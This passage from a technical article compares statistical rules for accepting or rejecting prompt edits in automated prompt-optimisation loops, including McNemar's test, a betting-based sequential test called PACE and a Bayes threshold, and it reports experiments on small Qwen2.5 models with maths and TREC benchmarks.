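2. Run both prompts on the next item, and ignore it if both are right or both are wrong.
3. Bet half the current wealth that the new prompt is the one that got it right. A fix multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a break multiplies it by 0.5.
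4. Accept the new prompt if wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

If fixes and breaks are equally likely, the bets are fair and wealth averages 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the loop checks. With no breaks, a new prompt needs eight fixes to pass, compared with five under McNemar's test.

If each bet is half of current wealth, wealth tends to grow only when more than 63% of the changed answers are fixes. In the example, the share is 8 in 13, or 62%, so wealth tends to shrink, and a real gain of 3 points would pass only by luck, however large the test. With bets of a fifth, wealth would grow, but it would typically take nearly 900 questions to reach 20.

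### PACE in practice

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another model proposed one prompt edit per round, and each edit was kept or rejected using the same 40 items. ZayxShawn then used 120 separate items to check whether each accepted edit had really helped.

Some runs started with a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Over five runs per model on school maths problems, the simple rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42% of them failed to raise accuracy on the separate items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the 1.5B model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and the simple rule 54, but the simple rule's results varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test with a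 fixed number of items chose edits as well as PACE did.

Other runs had no planted improvement, and the models answered with some randomness. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them failed the check. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the simple rule. However, there were only three of these runs per model, and Hu and Tang did not find such a loss in their pre-registered runs.

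The failure rates also sound worse than they are, because an edit that leaves accuracy unchanged counts as a failure. With the 3B model, every edit the simple rule accepted failed the check, yet the model ended with the same accuracy it started with.

The planted improvement was so large that almost any test would have accepted it. ZayxShawn then made the harmful instruction milder, which left about 18 points to gain. PACE gained 14 points on average, and the simple rule gained all 18. The simple rule ended with the better prompt even though about 17% of its edits were harmful.

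### A threshold that depends on the proposals

A significance test is equally strict whether good proposals are common or rare. The Bayes threshold takes this into account. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, s the standard deviation of these effects and σ the noise in a measured gain. If effects and noise are normal and independent, the expected true gain after measuring a gain x is

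(s²·x + σ²·μ)/(s² + σ²).

This is positive when x exceeds the threshold −μσ²/s². If the average proposal is neutral, the threshold is zero and the simple rule is right. If most proposals are harmful, the threshold rises with the noise and falls as the proposals become more varied.

Suppose the average rewrite loses 4 points and s is also 4 points, so about one in six rewrites is a real improvement. With q = 0.13 as before, the threshold is 1.6 points for 200 items and 20 points for 16 items. The next table gives each rule's average effect on true accuracy per proposal. Accepting every rewrite that improves true accuracy and rejecting all others would gain an average of 0.33 points per proposal.

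| Rule | 16 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain | −0.77 | +0.14 |
| 5% significance threshold | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| Bayes threshold | 0.00 | +0.19 |

With 16 items, the best rule produces almost no improvement, and it avoids harm by rejecting more than 99% of proposals. With 200 items, the significance test rejects so many real improvements that it does no better than accepting every measured gain.

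The Bayes threshold depends on the values used for μ and s. Rare rewrites that badly damage accuracy, such as some that Hu and Tang saw, can distort both. If 95% of rewrites have effects centred on −1 point with a standard deviation of 2, and the other 5% lose 50 points, fitting a normal curve to all of them gives a threshold of 0.2 points for 200 items. That would be far too lenient. The rewrites that lose 50 points would hardly ever show a measured gain, so only the ordinary rewrites matter for the decision, and their threshold is 1.6 points.

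### What the guarantees assume

The error rates of McNemar's test and PACE apply to one candidate, chosen before anyone sees its results on the test items. If a loop generates four rewrites, picks the top scorer and tests it on the same items, any of the four could pass by luck. With independent noise and no real improvements, a test at the 5% level would then accept a rewrite up to 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would restore the 5% limit, but on 16 questions a rewrite that breaks none would need to fix seven to pass, instead of five.

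Select-then-confirm avoids this problem, because picking the best of four on one half of the items cannot bias the scores on the other half. But the version Hu and Tang tested accepts any gain on the second half, so a useless rewrite still passes almost half the time. Splitting the items also makes both the choice and the check noisier, because each uses only half of them.

The Bayes threshold needs no correction for the number of candidates if its prior is correct and the noise is independent across candidates. However, it is based only on the next step, so it doesn't account for how accepting a change affects later proposals.

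All these rules assume fresh items. Once a loop has used the items to choose its incumbent, a changed answer is more likely to be a break than a fix, because the incumbent was lucky on those items. But if the proposer has seen the items, or new prompts inherit the incumbent's luck, useless changes can pass more often than the stated error rate. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee covers each decision, not the whole run. Even on fresh items, testing 100 useless proposals at the 5% level could lead to five false acceptances.

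### Why better decisions did not improve whole runs

Hu and Tang ran the one pre-registered comparison. The Bayes rule improved single decisions on fresh items, but none of the tested rules reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs. The 95% interval for the Bayes rule's average effect with 16 items was −4.3 to +0.1 points, so any benefit is probably small. The comparison did not include PACE.

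Part of the explanation is that the Bayes rule improved single decisions mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. That protects the current prompt, but a run also has to find improvements to end with a good prompt, and these were rare after the first rewrite.

Lock-in may also have made the simple rule stricter than it looks. When the incumbent had already won on the same 16 items, the measured gains from accepted changes were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. The overstatement was also smaller than predicted with 64 and 256 items. If lock-in is the reason, adding an explicit threshold would mostly block real improvements.

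A strict test does the most harm at the start of a run. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. The average effect of a first rewrite was probably positive, which would make the Bayes threshold negative, but McNemar's test required the same strong evidence as in later rounds. This may help explain its large losses on TREC. The Bayes rule used a separate prior for the first round, so applying the same standard in every round cannot explain its results. Its one clear failure was on GSM8K, where, using a prior based on a single earlier run, it ended 5.7 points behind the simple rule.

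A strict rule is easier to justify when each change takes work, such as a review before it goes into use. With ZayxShawn's 3B model and no planted improvement, a reviewer would have had to check about 13 edits per run that did not change accuracy if the search used the simple rule, and none if it used PACE.
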